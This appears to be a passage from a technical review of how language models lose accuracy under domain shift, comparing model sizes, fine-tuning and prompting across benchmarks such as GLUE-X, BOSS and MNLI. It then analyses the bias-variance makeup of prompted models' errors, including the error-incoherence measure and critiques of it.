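Hendrycks and colleagues compared 13 models on seven datasets. They split some datasets by source or category, such as Yelp reviews of American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants, and paired other datasets that share a task. Pretrained transformers usually lost less performance on the unseen data than older networks did. On a similarity task that shifted between two sets of image and video captions, the score of a network without pretraining fell from 75.7 to 38.3, while RoBERTa's stayed at about 94.

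Hendrycks and colleagues tested a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words a text contains. On film reviews, it lost 6.8 points from SST-2 to IMDb and 7.6 in the other direction, more than either size of BERT. On restaurant reviews, the result depended on the training cuisine. They had thought the classifier might be stable across domains because it is "high-bias but low-variance", but these results are only weak evidence about variance, since it also lacks BERT's pretraining.

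The next table compares the two sizes of BERT on eight shifts, from the three groups of datasets where Hendrycks and colleagues saw noticeable drops. On the twelve shifts between kinds of restaurant, both sizes lost less than 1 point on average. Scores are accuracy for film reviews, exact matches for questions about news articles, and correlation with human ratings (times 100) for sentence similarity. Because of rounding, a gap can differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown. A negative gap means the score rose after the shift.

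| Trained on → tested on | Base: in | Base: out | Base: gap | Large: in | Large: out | Large: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 91.9 | 87.5 | 4.4 | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 4.3 |
| CNN → Daily Mail | 53.2 | 46.7 | 6.6 | 67.2 | 59.8 | 7.4 |
| Daily Mail → CNN | 48.2 | 51.8 | −3.6 | 61.2 | 65.5 | −4.3 |
| Image captions → video captions | 91.8 | 89.5 | 2.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 2.3 |
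| Video captions → image captions | 92.4 | 85.8 | 6.6 | 93.9 | 86.8 | 7.1 |
| Headlines → news paraphrases | 87.0 | 69.9 | 17.1 | 88.3 | 63.6 | 24.7 |
| News paraphrases → headlines | 78.8 | 73.0 | 5.8 | 81.6 | 71.7 | 9.9 |

BERT-large has a wider gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores than BERT-base on five of the eight shifts, the same gap on two and a larger out-of-domain gain on one. It also scores higher than BERT-base out of domain on six of the eight. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that larger models reduce the gap for images but not for text. They also found that larger versions of ALBERT, a variant of BERT, don't reduce it.

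The table gives some evidence that the gap grows with model size, but most of it comes from one pair of sources, headlines and news paraphrases. Averaged over all eight shifts, the gap is 5.4 points for BERT-base and 7.1 for BERT-large. Without that pair, the averages are 3.4 and 3.7. On that pair, BERT-large scores lower than BERT-base on the unseen source, by 6.3 points in one direction and 1.3 in the other. But RoBERTa, which is about as large as BERT-large and had more pretraining data, beats both sizes of BERT in both directions, scoring 75.5 and 83.9. A high parameter count is therefore not enough to cause the failure. Hendrycks and colleagues report no spread between runs, and BERT-large is known to be unstable on small datasets, so part of the difference could be chance.

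Reducing the number of parameters did not help either. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT-base, started from a lower score but still lost 10.2 points from CNN to Daily Mail, compared with 6.6 for BERT-base.

### Harder domains and the choice of reference point

The CNN and Daily Mail results in the table also show why the gap can mislead. Both sizes of BERT seem to lose accuracy when trained on CNN and tested on Daily Mail, and to gain it in the reverse direction. This is probably because the Daily Mail questions are harder, since even models trained on Daily Mail score lower on them than CNN-trained models score on CNN.

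Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate these effects by using two reference points. Let $SS$ be the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, $ST$ its score on the target domain, and $TT$ the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain. Then

$$\text{source drop}=SS-ST,\qquad \text{target drop}=TT-ST.$$

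The source drop is the usual measure of lost accuracy. It equals the target drop plus $SS-TT$, which measures how much harder the target domain is, even for a model trained on it. From CNN to Daily Mail, BERT-base has a source drop of 6.6 points but a target drop of 1.5. From Daily Mail to CNN, its source drop is −3.6 and its target drop is 1.4. BERT-large's two target drops are 1.4 and 1.7. All four target drops are about the same, so model size makes almost no difference by this measure.

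In a numerical example by Calderon and colleagues, models trained and tested on the same domain score 90 on domain A, 80 on B and 70 on C.

| Trained on → tested on | Score | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| A → C | 75 | 15 | −5 |
| B → C | 65 | 15 | 5 |
| B → A | 95 | −15 | −5 |
| C → A | 80 | −10 | 10 |
| C → B | 75 | −5 | 5 |

The source drop and the target drop both average 2.5 points over all six shifts. The two averages must be equal because each domain is the source as often as it is the target. Testing only the shifts to harder domains (the top three rows) would give an average source drop of 15 points and an average target drop of 1.7.

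The target drop is also closer to what the variance explanation is about. The models behind $TT$ and $ST$ face the same test texts, so label noise contributes equally to both of their errors. For squared error, the noise cancels and leaves

$$\text{error}_{ST}-\text{error}_{TT}=\big(\text{bias}^2_{ST}-\text{bias}^2_{TT}\big)+\big(\text{variance}_{ST}-\text{variance}_{TT}\big).$$

The source drop compares errors on different texts, so it also includes any difference in how much annotators disagree about them. However, computing the target drop requires enough labeled text from the target domain to train a model, which most developers lack.

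People also lose accuracy on new datasets. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added 15 test sets from other sources to eight GLUE tasks. Human annotators, who saw instructions and a few examples from the familiar dataset, averaged 87.1 on familiar data and 80.1 on the new sets. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. The human drop is about half of the model's 14.6 points, so harder texts and different labeling conventions may explain up to half of the model's drop.

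### How widely the loss recurs

Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 models and seven tasks. They chose domains that differ naturally, such as product categories or topics on Reddit, and gave every domain in a task the same amount of training data. The next table gives their results for DeBERTa-large on the first four tasks and T5-large on the three that require writing. Scores are F1 for the first four tasks and similarity to a reference text for the other three.

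| Task | In domain | Out of domain | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 96.2 | 94.1 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Entailment (MNLI genres) | 90.4 | 88.9 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Sentiment toward each aspect of a product | 72.0 | 50.2 | 21.8 | 35.5 | 34.5 |
| Question answering | 74.5 | 74.1 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Question writing | 77.4 | 77.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
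| Summarization | 62.4 | 61.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Writing titles for reviews | 66.5 | 65.2 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

Performance on unseen domains falls on average in all seven tasks, but by about 2 points or less in six of them and nearly 22 in the other, where the model has to pick out the features of a product or service that a reviewer mentions. A general property of large networks should not produce such different results in models of similar size. The task and the distance between domains clearly matter more.

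Calderon and colleagues also found that the difference in difficulty, $SS-TT$, explains 83% of the variation in source drops on the entailment task but only 6% of the variation in target drops. They take this as a warning that a large source drop often reflects a hard target domain. The source drop includes $SS-TT$ by definition, which accounts for some of the relation, but the relation could not be this strong if target drops varied widely.

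Models generalize worse on benchmarks that look for difficult shifts. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks, each with one training set and three test sets. To choose the test sets, the researchers first fine-tuned a model, T5-large for most tasks, and preferred those on which it lost the most accuracy. T5-large trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on Amazon reviews and had the following results elsewhere.

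| Test set | Kind of text | Accuracy | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 95.6% | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 92.7% | No |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 89.3% | No |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 75.2% | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 49.9% | Yes |
| DynaSent | Sentences that people wrote to fool a model | 47.4% | Yes |

The average loss is 33 points on the three sets in BOSS, whereas the other three show an average gain of nearly 2. (DSC and IMDb have no neutral reviews, which makes them easier.) Yuan and colleagues chose sets that would keep the benchmark difficult, so the average loss on BOSS can't be used to estimate the loss on a typical new domain. The selection could also put T5-large at a slight disadvantage against smaller models, because they picked the test sets partly for T5-large's failures but not for the smaller models' failures.

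### Larger models within the same family

Comparing models of the same design helps show whether the accuracy loss grows with size. The GLUE-X study includes seven model families with at least two sizes each. The gaps in the last column are calculated from its average scores.

| Family | Parameters (millions) | In domain | Out of domain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 13, 109, 334 | 81.5, 85.9, 89.2 | 65.1, 67.8, 74.6 | 16.4, 18.1, 14.6 |
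| T5 | 61, 223, 738 | 80.4, 85.9, 87.7 | 65.4, 70.1, 72.8 | 14.9, 15.9, 14.9 |
| GPT-2 | 124, 355, 774 | 79.3, 81.8, 83.6 | 61.2, 65.0, 66.5 | 18.1, 16.8, 17.1 |
| BERT | 109, 335 | 82.1, 83.3 | 64.1, 65.8 | 18.0, 17.5 |
| RoBERTa | 125, 355 | 85.3, 87.8 | 68.7, 71.6 | 16.5, 16.2 |
| BART | 139, 406 | 83.0, 87.1 | 65.9, 70.4 | 17.2, 16.7 |
| XLNet | 117, 360 | 82.3, 86.8 | 64.6, 69.7 | 17.7, 17.1 |

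The gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores does not generally widen with model size. Across the ten steps from one size to the next, the out-of-domain score rises every time, while the gap narrows in seven and widens in three. In every family the largest model has a smaller gap than the smallest, although for T5 the difference is only 0.03 points. Many of the changes are around half a point, and Yang and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, so the narrowing may not be real in every case.

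The T5 results also show that the conclusion can depend on the units. From the smallest T5 to the middle one, the accuracy gap grows from 14.9 to 15.9 points, but as a share of in-domain accuracy it shrinks slightly, from 18.6% to 18.5%. The GLUE-X study ranks models by this percentage.

Calderon and colleagues likewise found that larger fine-tuned models did better both in and out of domain and had smaller performance drops, especially on classification tasks. Together, the two benchmarks cover far more shifts than the 2020 comparison of BERT-base and BERT-large, and their results suggest the opposite. Zhong and colleagues showed that BERT-large gets some examples wrong that smaller versions usually get right, but its gains on other examples outweigh these losses.

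Parameter count also predicts little about out-of-domain performance across model families. ALBERT-base, with 12 million parameters, had an out-of-domain score of 65.3 in GLUE-X, about the same as BERT-large, with 335 million. DistilBERT, with 66 million, scored 61.9. Yang and colleagues concluded that the type of model can matter more than its size.

### Models with the same in-domain accuracy

The GLUE-X scores allow a rough test of whether larger models have lower out-of-domain accuracy than smaller models with the same in-domain accuracy. In a linear fit to the average scores of all 19 fine-tuned models, in-domain accuracy explains about 93% of the variation in out-of-domain accuracy. The slope is about 1.2, so among these models, those with higher in-domain accuracy tend to have a smaller gap between the two.

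Larger models do not tend to fall below this line, as they should if surplus parameters did separate harm. The correlation between a model's distance above or below the line and the logarithm of its parameter count is about −0.05, which is practically zero. The smallest T5 is furthest above the line, followed by ELECTRA-large and T5-large, and ELECTRA-base is furthest below. Nineteen models from a few overlapping designs can't rule out a small effect, and averages over eight tasks could hide effects that cancel.

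Yuan and colleagues examined the same relationship by varying model size, training length, the number of examples and the number of trainable parameters, then plotting accuracy on each BOSS test set against accuracy on the training domain. They found three patterns.

Most often, as on all the sentiment and name-recognition sets, the points lay near a rising line with a slope below 1, so the gap widens as models improve. But the line covers improvements of every kind, including those from longer training and more data, so it doesn't show that adding parameters in particular widens the gap. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that more training data raised scores in and out of domain but also increased the drop on the writing tasks.

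On question answering, accuracy on the new sets rose slowly at first and then faster. The third pattern appeared when models trained on MNLI were tested on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool entailment models. Accuracy on ANLI first fell as models improved on MNLI, then rose. Models in the falling stretch have probably learned shortcuts that work on MNLI and that ANLI's writers exploited. Comparing two models from that stretch would suggest that better models generalize worse, even though the trend reverses for models past the turning point.

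The slope below 1 in BOSS and the slope of 1.2 in GLUE-X are compatible. BOSS included barely trained models, and as these improve from guessing, a gap has to open between their accuracy on familiar and unseen domains. All the models in GLUE-X had finished training and scored at least 79 on familiar data. The test sets in BOSS are also much harder.

### Models with up to 32 billion parameters

The fine-tuned models in these benchmarks have fewer than a billion parameters. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) included larger models, using four sizes of Meta's OPT and three of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on either MNLI or SNLI, then tested it on the other and on six more sentence-pair datasets. These include HANS, ANLI and PAWS. The sentence pairs in PAWS share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

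The main results use only 128 training examples and three runs per model. Boglioni and colleagues trained with LoRA and kept the language model's own output layer, so no new, randomly initialized head could distort the features. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The averages below are calculated from the separate scores on the seven unseen test sets.

| Model | MNLI: in domain | Unseen | Gap | SNLI: in domain | Unseen | Gap |
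|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 81.6 | 57.1 | 24.5 | 94.2 | 60.3 | 33.9 |
| OPT 6.7B | 84.7 | 60.2 | 24.5 | 94.3 | 60.2 | 34.1 |
| OPT 13B | 87.3 | 61.7 | 25.6 | 95.3 | 60.2 | 35.1 |
| OPT 30B | 89.0 | 63.5 | 25.5 | 96.1 | 63.9 | 32.2 |
| OLMo2 7B | 75.1 | 58.3 | 16.8 | 90.6 | 61.5 | 29.1 |
| OLMo2 13B | 61.2 | 53.9 | 7.3 | 80.4 | 55.9 | 24.5 |
| OLMo2 32B | 87.4 | 67.1 | 20.3 | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.8 |

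OLMo2 13B has the lowest accuracy on unseen sets. Its gap is the smallest in both halves of the table, but this is because it barely learned the task, not because it is robust. It scored below the 7B model on nearly every test set, including the two it was trained on, which looks more like a training problem than an effect of size.

The largest model in each family scored highest on unseen test sets in 24 of 28 cases (seven test sets for each family and training set). Making OPT eleven times larger raised its average on unseen sets by 6.4 points after training on MNLI and by 3.6 after training on SNLI. The gap between its accuracy on the training domain and on unseen sets widened by about 1 point in one case and narrowed by nearly 2 in the other.

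However, average accuracy can hide complete failures on individual sets. OPT 30B trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, no better than guessing, and the smallest OPT did no worse on PAWS. OLMo2 32B reached 69.6% on PAWS after the same training, but after training on MNLI it scored only 53.7% on SciTail, a school science set where OPT 30B scored 74.7%. Every model failed on at least one set, though at least one model succeeded on each. A tenfold increase in size can therefore fail to fix a particular failure. This is more consistent with squared bias than with variance, though accuracy alone can't settle it, because at an error rate of 50%, squared bias must be at least half the error and could be all of it.

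Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether a model that does well on one unseen set also does well on others, beyond what its in-domain accuracy predicts. They saved several versions of each model during a fine-tuning run. For version $t$ and test set $d$, they computed

$$e_t^d=s_t^d-f^d(s_t^{\text{in}}),$$

where $s_t^d$ is the score on the unseen set, $s_t^{\text{in}}$ is the in-domain score, and $f^d$ is a curve fitted to predict one from the other. The remainder $e_t^d$ is positive when a version does better than its in-domain score suggests. The correlation between the remainders for two test sets is their partial correlation.

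These correlations followed no consistent pattern. They should be positive for most pairs of test sets if training sometimes produced a generally robust version of a model and sometimes a generally fragile one, but two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not grow stronger with model size, and training on MNLI or SNLI made little difference. Jordan's image networks had shown no consistent pattern either.

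This is evidence against a single underlying weakness that affects all unseen domains at once, but it is compatible with learning variance, because chance in training could favor different domains at different moments. OPT's scores on unseen sets swung up and down during fine-tuning, while OLMo2's were much steadier. This variation is within one run rather than between runs, but it too depends more on the model family than on the number of parameters.

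Boglioni and colleagues studied only one task, and they could not establish whether the models' pretraining data included the test sets. The largest model they studied is also small by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 has about 20 times as many parameters.

### Medical text and planning in 2026

Two recent studies seem to give opposite results, and neither isolates the effect of size. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Italian medical tasks, with Qwen3-32B, which was prompted without fine-tuning. On familiar datasets, the best small model averaged 63.9 and Qwen3-32B averaged 54.7. On six datasets absent from the fine-tuning data, the small model averaged 39.3 and Qwen3-32B averaged 61.7.

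The unseen datasets cover only two of the five tasks, finding medical terms and answering exam questions. On those two tasks, the small model fell from 63.3 on familiar datasets to 39.3 on unseen ones, while the large model fell from 66.3 to 61.7. The difference between these drops can't be attributed to size alone, because the small models were fine-tuned and Qwen3-32B was prompted. The prompt also contained four worked examples from each dataset, including the six that were new to the small models, so Qwen3-32B's results are not out-of-domain accuracy as defined here.

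Fine-tuning had mixed effects on the unseen datasets, even at a fixed model size. Ferrazzi and colleagues compared the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model with the original version prompted with four examples. Fine-tuning raised scores on all three sets of medical terms, in one case from 15.7 to 44.7, but lowered them on all three sets of exam questions, in one case from 51.8 to 39.4.

The planning experiment had a much worse outcome. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write plans in a formal language. A "domain" here is a kind of planning problem, with its own objects, actions and rules about when each action is possible. The researchers generated 40,000 problems with solutions from ten domains, and a program checked whether each plan the model wrote would reach its goal.

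The model's plans were valid for 82.9% of new problems from the ten familiar domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two other domains. The plans for those 500 problems still had correct syntax and seldom included an impossible action, but they went in loops or wandered without reaching the goal. The model had apparently learned what plans look like and some of how actions work, but not how to pursue an unfamiliar goal.

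Belcamino and colleagues also trained three variants. One replaced meaningful names such as "truck" with arbitrary symbols, another used a more compact notation, and the third added reinforcement learning with a reward for valid plans. The variants scored between 71.4% and 78.1% on familiar domains, but all three again scored zero on the two unseen domains.

Belcamino and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of a severe gap in their setting, but they don't extend the conclusion to fine-tuning in general because they tested one small model on two unseen domains. They suggest that limited capacity or too few training domains may be the cause. If the cause is capacity, the remedy would be more parameters. Variance can also explain little of the error in this result, because errors that every run makes count as squared bias.

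## Bias and variance when one large model is prompted

Nearly all the models in earlier sections learned their task through fine-tuning. Many people now prompt a large model instead, describing the task in the input text, perhaps with a few worked examples, and leaving the parameters unchanged. Researchers call learning from examples in the prompt *in-context learning*. Prompting involves no fine-tuning variance and no random head that could distort the pretrained features. But the variance explanation is hard to test on a prompted model, which normally comes with neither a training set that separates seen domains from unseen ones nor several trained copies to compare.

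### Which domains a prompted model has not seen

Researchers can easily check whether a fine-tuning set or the examples in a prompt include reviews of laboratory pipettes, but they usually can't check whether the pretraining text did, because developers often don't disclose what they trained on. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) uses "out of distribution" for tasks unlike those in pretraining. To be sure that a task is new in this sense, researchers have to control the pretraining data or invent material that no corpus contains.

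Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, wrote grammars that generate strings of symbols and gave sample strings to 18 models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. Keeping a grammar and changing only its symbols is close to a covariate shift away from the pretraining text. In-context learning in Qwen2.5-7B performed worst when the symbols were tokens that rarely appear in pretraining, while fine-tuning was much less affected. A prompted model can therefore do badly on unfamiliar material even when the rule it has to learn is the same.

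Ghosh and colleagues doubt that ordinary datasets allow such a clean test. They found signs that models had already seen the data in MNLI, which many of the experiments described earlier use, and they found no precise boundary between familiar and unfamiliar examples.

### Prompting and fine-tuning at equal size

By 2023, several studies had reported that prompted models generalize better to unseen text than fine-tuned ones. Most of them compared a very large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) instead used the same seven sizes of OPT for both methods. They gave each method 16 examples from RTE or MNLI, in ten different draws, and tested the models on the HANS patterns that target the word-overlap shortcut. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average HANS accuracy was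 with fine-tuning than with prompting.

| Parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | 1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

When the models were the same size, prompting never beat fine-tuning by more than 2 points. Prompting looks much better when the prompted model is larger. With RTE examples, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter one by 11 points.

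Both methods varied widely between draws. With MNLI examples, the largest prompted model did well on HANS in only four draws out of ten. Its weights were the same every time, so the variance came from the choice of examples rather than from differences between trained copies. This choice affects a prompted model much as the training sample affects a fine-tuned one.

Fine-tuning also produced several checkpoints per run, and the results depended on which one was used. When Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on familiar text, only the largest models did well on HANS. When they chose by accuracy on HANS itself, some smaller models did well too, but a developer can't do this without labeled target examples.

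OPT accepts only 2,048 tokens of input, too few for even 32 RTE examples. Later models can accept far more. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on training sets with putting all or a large part of each set in the model's prompt. The data used invented words and people so that pretraining could not supply the answers. For example, after learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.

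Prompting usually did better than fine-tuning. In one test, the training data gave the names of fictional celebrities followed by their descriptions, and the model had to pick the right name for a description from four options. It was almost always right with the data in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning, compared with 25% accuracy for random guessing. The fine-tuned model tended to pick names that had appeared as answers in training. If other fine-tuning runs give the same result, nearly all of that error is squared bias, because variance's share of the error rate can't exceed the average accuracy, which would be close to zero.

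Lampinen and colleagues put the training data in a model's prompt, had the model draw inferences from it, and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then improved greatly and in many cases did better than prompting, so its weakness lay partly in what the data had contained. Prompting also helped little with categories about which the data gave only one fact. But these tests require new inferences from given facts, so they provide little evidence about generalization to new kinds of text.

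The artificial languages come closer to a change of domain. Ghosh and colleagues taught models one language and tested them on five others, each with one more altered grammar rule than the last. They measured how reliably a model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. Fine-tuning was usually better on the original language, but the two methods did about equally well on the altered ones, and both succeeded only on the nearest. On MNLI, however, fine-tuning generalized better. The researchers take this conflict as a reason to distrust natural-language datasets for comparing the methods. But artificial languages have no meaning and may be a poor guide to how models handle reviews or news.

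Model size mattered more for prompting than for fine-tuning. With enough examples, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 on the original language, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Prompted with up to 32 examples, the model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. The largest model in a family was often the best at in-context learning, but Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 12-billion-parameter one.

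### What one trained copy can reveal

None of these comparisons separates bias from variance. With a single prompted model, a researcher can ask the same question many times and see how much the answers differ, but this measures sampling variance. Let $\theta$ be the weights of one trained copy and $m_\theta$ its average prediction over repeated answers to one question. Leaving label noise aside, the law of total variance divides the expected squared error over all copies and answers into three parts:

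$$\mathbb E\big[(y-h)^2\big]=\underbrace{(y-\bar h)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(m_\theta)}_{\text{between copies}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(h\,|\,\theta)\big]}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

Someone with one copy of the model can estimate its sampling variance and $(y-m_\theta)^2$. Averaged over copies, the second quantity equals the sum of the first two terms, squared bias and learning variance. Treating it as squared bias therefore counts learning variance as bias.

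Suppose half of all pretraining runs would produce a model that always answers a certain question correctly, and the other half would produce one that always gets it wrong. The average error rate is 0.5, of which 0.25 is squared bias and 0.25 is variance between runs. Asking any one of these models the question repeatedly would show no variance.

### Measuring error-incoherence

With that restriction, Hägele and colleagues made the most extensive attempt to divide the errors of large prompted models into bias and variance, in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. Their main measure is *error-incoherence*, the share of total error that is variance:

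$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i\text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\text{error}_i},$$

where the sums run over questions. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time.

For multiple-choice questions, they mainly use cross-entropy loss. Let $f_c$ be the probability that an answer gives to option $c$, and let $y_c$ be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Then

$$-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_c y_c\log f_c\Big]=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]}_{\text{variance}},\qquad \bar f_c=\frac{e^{\mathbb E[\log f_c]}}{Z}.$$

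(The first minus sign is missing from the published formula.) The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/q_c)$ measures how far $q$ is from $p$, and $Z$ makes the average probabilities $\bar f_c$ add up to 1. Substituting $\bar f$ into the variance term reduces it to $-\log Z$. The bias term becomes $\log Z-\mathbb E[\log f_k]$ for the correct option $k$, so the two terms add up to the expected loss. $Z$ equals 1 when all the answers are identical and shrinks as they become more different.

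The tests included GPQA's science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its goals. In SWE-bench Verified, models had to fix 500 real software problems, and the researchers recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. They split the failure rate into squared bias and variance, as Zhong and colleagues did with BERT's error rate, but used repeated attempts by one model instead of separately trained copies.

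The frontier models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. To study the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues used the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters, along with Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers per question came from ten prompts, each with a different set of examples and sampled three times, so the measured variance there also includes the effect of the examples.

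### Longer reasoning and larger models

Variance made up a larger share of error when models wrote longer reasoning before answering and, in SWE-bench, when they took more actions. Questions that need long reasoning also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The variance share was clearly higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both.

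This still doesn't show that length causes inconsistency, because an attempt that reaches an unusual answer may need a longer argument. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models grew, total error fell in every group, while the share of error due to variance fell on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Squared bias shrank about as quickly on the hardest questions as on the others, but variance shrank more slowly. Gemma 3 followed roughly the same pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not.

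A model's variance share can rise without the model becoming less reliable. Suppose three models each answer the same question many times, and we count the error rate as a squared error, as before.

| Model | Correct answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Medium | 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Large | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

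Under this loss, the variance share for a single question equals the accuracy, so it rises as the model improves. The share over a set of questions can still fall. For example, a small model that gets each of ten questions right in 80% of attempts has a variance share of 80%, while a larger model that always gets the same nine right and the tenth wrong has a share of zero. Something similar may happen on easy questions, where the remaining errors could include mistakes in the answer key. Hägele and colleagues assume that the key contains no mistakes, so any it does contain count as bias.

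In a separate experiment, they trained small transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the variance must have come from the different starting points, not sampling.

Hägele and colleagues compared questions by difficulty rather than by how familiar the text was, so their study bears only indirectly on unseen domains. A question can be hard even in a subject that the pretraining data covered thoroughly. A more direct test would be to ask a model repeatedly about languages whose distance from the training language is known, like those Ghosh and colleagues used.

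### Criticism and newer measurements

Soon after the study appeared, the LessWrong user RobertM objected to it in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. RobertM argued that in most of the experiments the variance share stayed level or fell as models grew, but that the publicity stressed the exceptions. RobertM also pointed out that the measure rates a nearly perfect model as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, and a broken model that always gives the same answer as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers agreed with some of this and said that using the word "coherence" for one narrow property had caused confusion. The revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues now describe its relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent".

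*An Investigation of Model Coherence*, which had objected to the cross-entropy formula, also repeated the comparison of sizes. The largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had a higher variance share than the smallest under the original measure, but incoherence fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family under each of four alternative measures. The trend with size therefore depends heavily on the formula. The results on reasoning length may depend on it less, because the frontier models gave a probability for each option in the main multiple-choice runs instead of choosing one.

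Repeated answers can also agree on a mistake. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, took 20 answers per question and looked at questions where the majority was wrong. The wrong answers tended to fall on a single option, especially in larger models and in models trained to reason at length. Selecting questions that the majority gets wrong favors consistent errors, so this doesn't show what share of all errors they make up. But it does limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers and $\kappa$ the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. With enough samples, a vote picks the correct answer if

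$$p-\kappa(1-p)>0.$$

If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over three options, the left side is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and voting over enough samples tends to pick the correct answer. If all its errors fall on one option, the left side is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and more samples make voting more likely to return that wrong option.

Hägele and colleagues tested averaging with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while squared bias stayed the same. But averaging can't remove an error that got into the weights by chance during pretraining, and the same is true of averaging fine-tuned copies that share a checkpoint.

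Agents that take several steps can also be consistently wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares repeated attempts by four models at the same tasks. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on tasks where a model followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% where it followed four or more. On hard tasks, though, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were scored as wrong. About 30% of those failures came from the scoring method, so the agent reliably reached a wrong answer in more than half of the 61 cases.

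Potash's *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, for a different kind of consistency. Each model estimated the probability of an event directly and also estimated the quantities needed to calculate it, such as how likely a news source is to be careful and how likely the event is if the source is or isn't careful. The direct and calculated probabilities should match. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate discrepancies that persist from those that vary with the wording. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, equivalent to about 6 percentage points near a probability of 50%. GLM's discrepancy was mostly noise, which averaging would reduce, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings.

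In Potash's test, longer reasoning was not associated with larger discrepancies, either across models or across different wordings of the same question. Although the two most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer and three of the less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200, GLM used more tokens than Gemini and had less persistent inconsistency. Potash measured whether related answers fit together, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured whether repeated answers agree, so the test does not repeat their earlier study.
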